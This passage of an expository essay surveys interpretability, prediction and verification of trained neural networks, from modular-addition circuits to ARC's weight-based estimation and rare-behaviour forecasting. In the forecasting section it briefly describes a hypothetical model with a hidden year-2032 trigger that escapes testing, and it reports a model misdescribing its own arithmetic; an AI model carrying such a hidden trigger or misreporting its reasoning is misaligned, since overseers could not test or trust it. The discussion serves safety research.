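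Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes computing time into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they select the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P

The first part is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The second part is what still looks random to that learner.

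The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator and its seed are short, but it looks like noise to a learner with limited time. Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity (structural information) is close to zero and that nearly all of its bits count as random. A constantly repeating string has little structural or random information.

They also trained language models to predict what elementary cellular automata do to a random starting row after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which has a simple pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, one of Wolfram's main examples of irreducibility. They kept improving on rule 54 as they got more computing time, and it had by far the highest epiplexity of the three. Each rule is specified by eight bits, so a very short program can produce data from which a network learns a great deal,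 and the resulting network may be much longer than that program.

The order of the data can also affect how much structure a model learns. In one experiment, models learned from chess games written with either the moves first and the final position last, or the reverse. Predicting the position from the moves only requires following the rules. Games with the position first were harder to predict, but the models learned more structure from them.

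Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks, using prequential or requential coding. The prequential estimates are usually several times larger, but both methods rank datasets similarly. Finzi and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This bound is far slower than the growth they see in natural data, so the theory leaves much of that growth unexplained.

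Qiu and colleagues used requential coding to compare what models learned from five billion pieces of different kinds of data. Models trained on text had the longest descriptions, followed by those trained on images, while models trained on random strings or simple repeating ones had very short descriptions. But for typical datasets, the structure a model learns is orders of magnitude smaller than the part of the data that stays random.

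### One model beside its training text

Qwen 3.5 2B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2026, illustrates these proportions. Bravo and colleagues compressed it losslessly to 3.02 gigabytes, or about 10.6 bits per weight, which implies about 2.27 billion weights. Suppose its developers trained it on 20 pieces of text per weight, or about 45 billion pieces, and that a code that ignores context needs 10 bits per piece, which the model's predictions reduce to four. The amount of text and both code lengths are only illustrative.

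| Message | Length in billions of bits |
|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 36 |
| Weights, exactly compressed | 24 |
| Weights rounded to four bits | 9 |
| Training text, coded with the model | 182 |
| Training text, coded without context | 454 |

The model saves 272 billion bits in encoding the text, about 30 times its own size at four bits per weight. The savings match the model's size after about 1.5 billion pieces of text. This conclusion hardly depends on the exact savings per piece, because with 20 pieces of text per weight, a four-bit model of any size adds only 0.2 bits per piece, and less if its developers use more text. Such a model can't just be a list of its training data, because most of the data would not fit.

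Qwen 3.5 2B is very large compared with programs that people write. A program of a million lines, with 40 characters per line and eight bits per character, takes 320 million bits before compression, and few people could claim to understand all of it. At four bits per weight, Qwen 3.5 2B takes 28 times as many bits. Llama-3.1-405B, also at four bits per weight, takes 1.62 trillion bits, about 5,000 times as many as the program. At one bit per weight, it would still take more than 1,200 times as many.

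These lengths are upper limits, and much shorter descriptions may exist. The shortest descriptions found so far are recipes for repeating the training, but someone who wants to understand a network, or to prove something about it without checking every weight, needs a short description of what the finished network does.

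## What researchers find when they reverse-engineer trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which steps a trained network carries out from its weights and internal signals, then test their account by changing those steps and watching the output. Wolfram holds that training almost never produces an understandable mechanism, and if he is right, this work should nearly always fail.

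### Addition on a circle

Reverse-engineering has succeeded most completely on a small network that adds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights that they had trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Modular addition is a standard task in research on grokking. The network represents numbers as points on circles and adds their angles.

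Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. One of the network's circles has a frequency of 14, which means that counting up by one moves 14/113 of the way round. The calculation on this circle goes as follows:

1. The number 50 sits at an angle of 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It combines them with the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here this gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786. A similar rule gives the sine. Together they mark a point at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 sits.
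3. For each possible answer from 0 to 112, the network takes the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point. The cosine is 1 for 17 and smaller for every other answer.
4. It does the same on four more circles, with frequencies 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

One circle would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But on the first circle, 9 and 25 are both only 3.2 degrees from 17, and they score 0.998 to its 1. They are farther from 17 on the other circles. If all five circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and the next-highest score is 2.59, for 1 and 33.

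Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's signals rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They then found that the last step, from the middle layer to the outputs, consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Most units in the middle layer use only one frequency. The best evidence is that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

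They also replaced the network's outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosines, which has only five numbers to fit. This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the outputs and cut the loss on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its original value, so what it left out was mostly clutter. As we would expect from the padding argument, the network is a long program that computes a function with a short description. But it also contains a mechanism that a person can follow, which is clear evidence against Wolfram's claim, at least for this network.

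### Variants of the same method

Nothing is special about these five frequencies. There are 56 available, which makes 3.8 million possible sets of five, and some networks use more or fewer than five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, meaning that their random starting weights happened to give them a head start. So although the general method looks designed, some of its details depend on chance in the starting weights.

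Some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Zhong and colleagues discovered this variant, which McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. Researchers call it the pizza algorithm and the original the clock. The average lies in the direction halfway between the two points, so it still carries information about the sum. But if the points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is the centre, and the network must use its other circles. One network can contain both algorithms.

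McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract method. Each unit responds only when the answer lies in a particular stretch of its circle, and units on different circles together narrow the answer down to one number. This is like identifying a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every rival by a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 113. Eleven are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. Quite different programs can implement this method, so finding it in a network doesn't reveal every step the network takes.

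A formula can also fit a network's outputs closely even when the network works differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock's formulas explain 81 per cent of the variation in the outputs of an artificial pizza network. A better test uses the score of the right answer. In a pizza network, this score depends mainly on the difference between the two inputs, so it varies little among pairs with the same difference. Variation among such pairs made up 17 per cent of the score's total variation in a known pizza network and 85 per cent in a known clock. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the share was between 97.6 and 99.0 per cent in every run, under every learning rule tested, so all these networks resembled clocks.

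Multiplication modulo a prime seemed at first to have no such tidy solution, because the networks appeared to use all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from how researchers had analysed them. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses a few frequencies and a clock. A network can therefore look irregular only because nobody has yet found the right way to describe it, which makes apparent irregularity weaker evidence that it has no mechanism.

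The trigonometric method also appears in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a model that produces its answers as pictures. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a network whose task includes addition as only one step, and found a unit in it that closely matches the known solution.

### Arithmetic in a language model

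Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and their methods are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes many partial rules rather than a single procedure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second model to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million "features", signals that are usually off and often stand for a recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to an answer.

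To add 36 and 59, the model does two calculations at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which doesn't appear in the trace.

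Neither route is a general procedure for addition, but each is a mechanism. The feature for a 6 plus a 9 was also active outside written sums, and a list of memorised sums would not transfer in this way. It was active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation for volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, making the year of publication 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

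The difference from the small network is also smaller than it first appears. The last-digit route is addition modulo 10, and Kunin and colleagues mention several studies that found wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic. The later work therefore supports the picture of partial rules, but shows that some of them are precise and that the model reuses them widely.

### What single neurons do

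Researchers can also examine a network's parts without choosing a task. The natural parts are neurons, the units in its hidden layers. For years many researchers thought that single neurons were hard to interpret because they often respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

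In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative signals separately and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and only about 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated things have spread from one job to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

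Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how weak a signal one counts and on what one considers a single job. But they have changed greatly since 2023. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started that year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and network design each explain part of the change. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

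Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested these ideas on a newer Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of signals in the chosen groups raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time, but the test used random passages, most of which are easy to rule out. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong signals piece by piece. The simulation undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

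In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated, about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking program, but it promotes the name John for both. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations using neurons need no more parts than explanations using learned features.

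These findings are evidence against comparing a network to a dry-stone wall, whose stones have no purpose of their own. But a network with legible parts can still be too large to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Labelling each neuron needed for a single prediction in the largest model would take nearly three million words, even at only ten words per neuron, and the labels would still leave out how the neurons affect one another.

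Signals also combine in a less orderly way than their labels suggest. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single pattern that steered a language model toward a different task at each of four strengths when added to the model's internal signals. Adding together two patterns that each worked for one task could also produce a pattern for an unrelated third task.

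### Forcing networks to be legible

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform a given task while the rest of the model was held at its average values. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on code.

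One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, matching the mark that opened it. It has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double, then an attention step copies that information to the place where the quotation should end. Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make a mistake, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a similar method.

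Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. With the total number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

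The sparse models show that understandable programs for these tasks exist and that ordinary training doesn't find them. The number of non-zero weights is close to the quantity that Musat linked to Kolmogorov complexity, so Gao and colleagues in effect imposed a stronger preference for short programs than ordinary training has, if it has one at all. The result fits Wolfram's view of what training finds by default, but not his view of whether an understandable alternative is possible.

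### Simple programs or simple functions?

Zach Furman takes the more optimistic findings as signs of a general principle. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. Besides modular addition, Furman's main example is an image network in which a neuron for dog heads receives input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help to recognise both wheels and faces. Furman presents the idea as a hypothesis and accepts that such cases don't prove a consistent preference for simplicity.

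A reader objected in the comments that generalisation concerns the function a network learns. Two programs that give the same output for every input make the same mistakes, so a preference for simple functions would explain the success of networks whatever their programs look like. Furman agreed that the claim to be explained is about functions, but replied that training changes a particular set of weights rather than acting on the function directly, and that two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Furman therefore puts an "effective program" between the weights and the function, meaning the computation left after ignoring idle or redundant parts.

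The objection is correct about what accuracy depends on, and Furman is right that programs affect what training can reach. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, for example, a very short program for parity existed, but gradient descent from random weights didn't find it. That also makes it hard to say that training simply searches for short programs. To support Furman's view over the rival one, researchers would need to show that a measure of effective programs predicts training results better than the function's complexity does. As Furman acknowledges, researchers haven't yet agreed on a definition of an effective program.

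### Which networks get explained

Furman remarks that researchers who look carefully tend to find something mechanistic, but these researchers don't choose their cases at random. The mathematical structure of modular addition was already known, so Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day working out each one by hand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published examples a biased sample. Even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

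Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The account of modular addition does well by this standard, because it predicted which frequencies researchers could remove without hurting the network's performance. A label for a neuron is weaker evidence unless it also predicts what happens when someone changes the neuron.

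An explanation can also leave out a part of what the network does that matters. If a language model's loss is 2 nats per piece of text, a rise of 2.9 per cent lowers the probability of the correct next piece by about 6 per cent on average. That difference is small for most purposes, but the missing part could include rare abilities that hardly affect average loss.

No one has explained a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained their network. Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, which is close to Wolfram's position. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted focus away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models. Its reasons include the need for safety work on current models, so the change isn't evidence that the aim is impossible.

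Wolfram allows for partial successes, since he expects every irreducible process to contain pockets of reducibility. But his example of a pocket in machine learning was the smooth fall in loss during training, which is a regularity in the overall result. The circles and the table of last digits are working parts that researchers can identify and alter, and they can predict how the answer will change. His claim that there is no mechanism to find is therefore wrong for some networks and for some parts of large ones. He could still be right that large models have no complete explanation.

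## Whether a network's behaviour can be predicted without running it

People might be able to predict a trained network's behaviour without being able to explain it fully. Wolfram doubts this because he expects trained networks to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour faster than running them. A program's length doesn't determine how predictable it is. The cellular automaton Rule 110 fits into eight bits, yet it can carry out any computation, and nobody knows a general shortcut to its results. If a very wide network has truly random weights, no program much shorter than the list of weights can reproduce them, but a one-line formula describes the statistics of the network's outputs.

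### Random weights with predictable statistics

Theorists call the joint bell curve of a very wide random network's outputs the Gaussian-process limit. Suppose two inputs of equal length have an angle θ between them. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no added constants, the correlation between the outputs is

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

The correlation for each further layer comes from applying the same formula to the angle whose cosine is the previous layer's correlation. For inputs at right angles, the correlation is 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.60 with three.

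This formula averages over all random networks of the same design, so it can't predict what one particular network does. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that most theory of wide networks fixes the inputs and varies the weights. To predict a given network, one has to fix the weights and vary the inputs.

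### Running time and logical depth

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Charles Bennett proposed a measure of running time, which K leaves out. The logical depth of an object is the running time of its shortest program, or of the fastest program that is nearly as short. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program contains a full copy of them and only has to print it. The weights of AlphaZero are probably deep, since the only known short program for them repeats thousands of hours of training.

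A network whose weights are deep, meaning that they take a long computation to produce, isn't necessarily hard to predict, because anyone who has the weights can skip the training. The difficulty depends on how much computation is still needed to get from the weights to the answer, and that varies with whether the question is about a single output, an average over many inputs, or a trend across many networks.

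### Single outputs and long chains of reasoning

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each piece of text it processes, so a shortcut for predicting a single output can save only part of a known amount of work. A model that reasons at length can carry out a much longer computation, because each piece of text it writes depends on the earlier ones.

Suppose a model correctly simulates rule 110 by writing out each row. If rule 110 is irreducible, there is no shortcut to the thousandth row, but an ordinary program can compute the rows instead of the model. The program updates a cell by looking up one entry in a table, while a model with a trillion weights uses about two trillion operations on each piece of text. The irreducibility comes from the task, and anyone who knows what the model is computing can predict its answer with a tiny fraction of the computation.

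Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, gives a measure of how often a cheaper program can predict a model's next step. A small model drafts several pieces of text, and the large model checks them all at the same time. It keeps the draft up to the first piece it rejects, replaces that piece with its own choice, and the process repeats. The acceptance rule ensures that the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts each piece with probability α and the small model drafts γ pieces at a time, each check yields on average

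(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

pieces of text. With α = 0.75 and seven drafted pieces, this is 3.6.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) measured the acceptance rate, α, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. On English-to-German translation, a model with 77 million weights matched the choices of one with 11 billion about 75 per cent of the time when both always took the most likely next token. When both sampled from their predicted probabilities, the acceptance rate was 62 per cent. So a program less than a hundredth of the size can predict most of the large model's steps.

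These shortcuts don't predict the whole text. If agreement on each piece were independent of the others, the small model would reproduce a passage of 100 pieces only about three times in ten trillion. The method saves time because the large model checks the drafted pieces in parallel, but the large model still has to do the arithmetic for every piece, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will reject.

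### The matching sampling principle

Many practical questions are about averages, such as how often a network answers correctly, which can be estimated from a random sample of inputs instead of all of them. With N random inputs, the expected squared error of the estimate is the variance of a single output divided by N, however many possible inputs there are. Ten thousand runs can therefore estimate a success rate to within about half a percentage point, but they are almost useless for learning about an event that happens once in a billion runs.

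The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such quantities from the weights. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjecture that every network design has an estimator that reads the weights and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. The estimator also receives an explanation of the particular network, which can be as long as the weights and need not make sense to a person. To prevent the explanation from containing just the answer, they require the estimator to do well on average over many questions about the network.

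The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no exact definition of this word, but the central rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of the first 1,000 numbers checked do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 per cent, for lack of any reason to expect otherwise, and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives about 50.000002 per cent.

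Neyman and colleagues use an example to explain why such a method should match sampling, even though its caution seems to throw away useful evidence. A circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a rough analysis gives an estimate of 50 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The circuit might, however, ignore all but ten of its inputs and happen to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of the 1,024 patterns of those ten. If the explanation identifies the ten inputs, the estimator can check every pattern and get the exact answer in about a tenth of the runs. The argument assumes that every large deviation from a rough estimate has a short explanation, an idea related to the no-coincidence conjecture.

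The potential gains are much larger for rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^(−18). Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability from a few million runs, while ordinary sampling would take about 10^18.

### Estimating a random network's average from its weights

Wu and colleagues carried out this programme for fully connected networks with random weights. Their method pushes a description of all inputs through the network at once. In its simplest form, the description consists of averages and variances. Take a ReLU network that is 256 units wide, with weights drawn from a bell curve of variance 2/256 and inputs that vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1:

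1. A unit in the first hidden layer adds up 256 weighted inputs. The squares of its weights add up to about 2, so its sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2.
2. The ReLU rule turns the negative half of this curve into zeros. The unit's output then has a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682.
3. Suppose the weights into a unit in the second layer add up to 1 and their squares add up to 2. Its sum has a mean of 0.564 and, if the first-layer units vary independently, a variance of 2 × 0.682, or about 1.36.
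4. Treating this sum as another bell curve and applying ReLU gives an average output of 0.80 and a variance of 0.74.

If a unit's sum is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x.

Steps 3 and 4 are only approximately right. Units in the same layer share their inputs, so they don't vary independently, and their weighted sum doesn't follow an exact bell curve. Wu and colleagues correct for this by also tracking cumulants, statistics that describe how pairs, triples and quadruples of units vary together. Cumulants of three or more units are zero if the distribution is an exact bell curve. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error fall in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove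 that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, their best version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly used ReLU.

At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, one version estimated probabilities around one in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30 per cent. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695.

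This is good evidence that incompressible weights can have predictable averages. The method also succeeds on programs that are typical in the plainest sense, and it works because nobody selected their weights. However, the efficiency figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) acknowledges that ARC's code often takes longer than sampling in practice because the researchers haven't optimised it for the hardware.

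### Where depth defeats the method

With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the most detailed version was already worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. They don't know whether any method that only reads the weights can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks.

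ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd set up a public competition in 2026 to improve these methods. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and entrants could sample as well as read the weights. One entrant surveyed the published solutions with help from a language model in *A technique census of Phase 1*. According to this survey, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, and the method became unstable at that depth. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. Simple propagation had about 40 times the squared error of ordinary sampling, because small errors in the averages carried over from each layer to the next.

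The best published solutions sampled inputs but also used the network's structure. One team used a quick calculation from the weights to find units that were almost always on or off, then used its samples on the rest. Others chose their test inputs in a regular geometric pattern instead of at random. The survey is weak evidence about the best possible methods, since the teams with the highest scores hadn't published theirs. But it suggests that combining sampling with structural analysis can work better than using no samples.

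The second phase closed on 17 October 2026. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, it used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. These should suit cumulant methods much better, because L/n is one-eighth of its first-phase value. By the conjectured formula, the third-order error should be about 512 times lower.

### Small trained networks

Training can make a few complicated interactions among many units matter more than all the averages and pairwise relationships. The method for random networks would leave out those interactions, so predicting a trained network's behaviour requires an explanation of its particular structure. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) attempts to explain tiny networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest, with the aim of calculating each network's accuracy from its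 weights.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

When the input is two numbers, each possible input is a point on a plane. The smallest network divides this plane into wedges and applies a simple linear rule in each. The rule provably gives the right answer in all but two wedges. In those two, it compares the numbers using weights that differ by only about one part in 2,048, so it fails only when the numbers are nearly equal. It fails on about one part in 13,000 of the plane, which is close to the measured error rate. Finding this failure rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

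The number of such regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so nobody can check them one by one in the largest network. Researchers did work out what some of its units do. One tracks the largest of the numbers so far, excluding the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raises that maximum. Using these ideas, they built a 22-unit network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate, better than the trained one. But most of the trained network's 16 units have dense connections that they couldn't interpret, and they couldn't use their partial understanding to estimate its accuracy well.

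A group of specialists thus failed to explain a network with 432 weights, although Nanda and colleagues had explained one with 225,000. The networks performed different tasks, and the explanations were held to different standards. An account of a network's main mechanism can explain 95 per cent of the variation in its outputs and still be too imprecise to predict how often the network fails.

### Rare outputs of language models

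Researchers at ARC also tested transformers with one to four layers (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). They fed in random text, drawing each word or part of a word independently. The rare event was that the model's most likely next word was a particular one, such as "tree". They chose words for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computing as 100,000 runs of the model. They took the correct probabilities from a separate test of a billion runs.

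Their best method based on the network's internal signals ran the model on a sample of inputs, split each signal in the last layer into two parts, and recombined parts from different runs. With n runs this gives n² combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. This method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice, did better still. So the most effective method for these trained models still involved running them. Even the method based on internal signals wasn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, since it used samples and examined only the last layer.

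One can also forecast a language model's rare behaviour from a smaller test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in a test, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in a specified harmful way, even if it never did so during the test. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests. By extrapolating this trend, they predicted when harmful behaviour would appear among up to 1,000 times as many requests.

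A forecast extrapolated from test requests doesn't require understanding what happens inside the model, so it is practical for large models. But it assumes that later requests resemble the test requests and that the trend continues. It would fail for a model Hilton describes, which behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. If no test request convinces the model that it is 2032, the test shows no trend to extrapolate. ARC hopes that reading the weights could reveal the branch that checks the year, but no current method can do this reliably.

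Trends across models are easier to predict than rare events within a single model. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is an example of what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility. The method predicts a network's average loss before the network is trained, but not which questions it will get wrong.

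### No trained network is known to be irreducible

None of the work above tries to prove that a trained network is irreducible, which would require ruling out every faster method. Researchers can't yet match sampling on a 432-weight network, but this shows only that the methods they tried fall short.

Some networks probably can't be predicted from their weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody could efficiently learn more from its code than from running it, and the same should be possible for a network's weights. Nobody knows whether ordinary training ever hides structure this way, but there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would do so without someone scrambling the network on purpose. ARC proposes to handle such cases by watching the training and recording structure as it forms.

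Known shortcuts for networks with typical weights therefore depend on width and randomness, and they work less well in deeper networks. Shortcuts for trained networks depend on learned structure that another model can imitate or a researcher can find. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is optimistic that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, including large language models. But he concedes that the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems from a simple source is to run it. He puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50 per cent, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

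The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into a better estimate of its behaviour. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View* that success on simple examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

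## Whether properties of a trained network can be proved

Verification means proving that a network has a stated property on every input in a stated set, for example that no slight change to a particular photograph changes the label the network gives it. An estimate of how often a network fails can be useful even if it is slightly wrong, but a proof can't have any exceptions. The set is usually far too large to check one input at a time, so a proof has to deal with many inputs at once.

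### Bounds for many inputs at once

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and its output is a + b. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
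3. The output, a + b, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The ranges don't reflect that both units depend on the same input, and in a deep network the resulting overestimate can grow from layer to layer.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is zero or more, b is zero and a is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and b is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so they prove the property. But each unit that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 100 such units can create as many as 2^100 cases, or about 10^30.

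Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input. When x is between −1 and 1, a never rises above the straight line (1 + x)/2, and b never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and shows that the output is at most 1, without any splitting. Straight lines are usually only approximations too, so the leading programs combine them with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. They calculate line bounds for a whole region, split the region if the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

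### Hard cases exist, but training may not produce them

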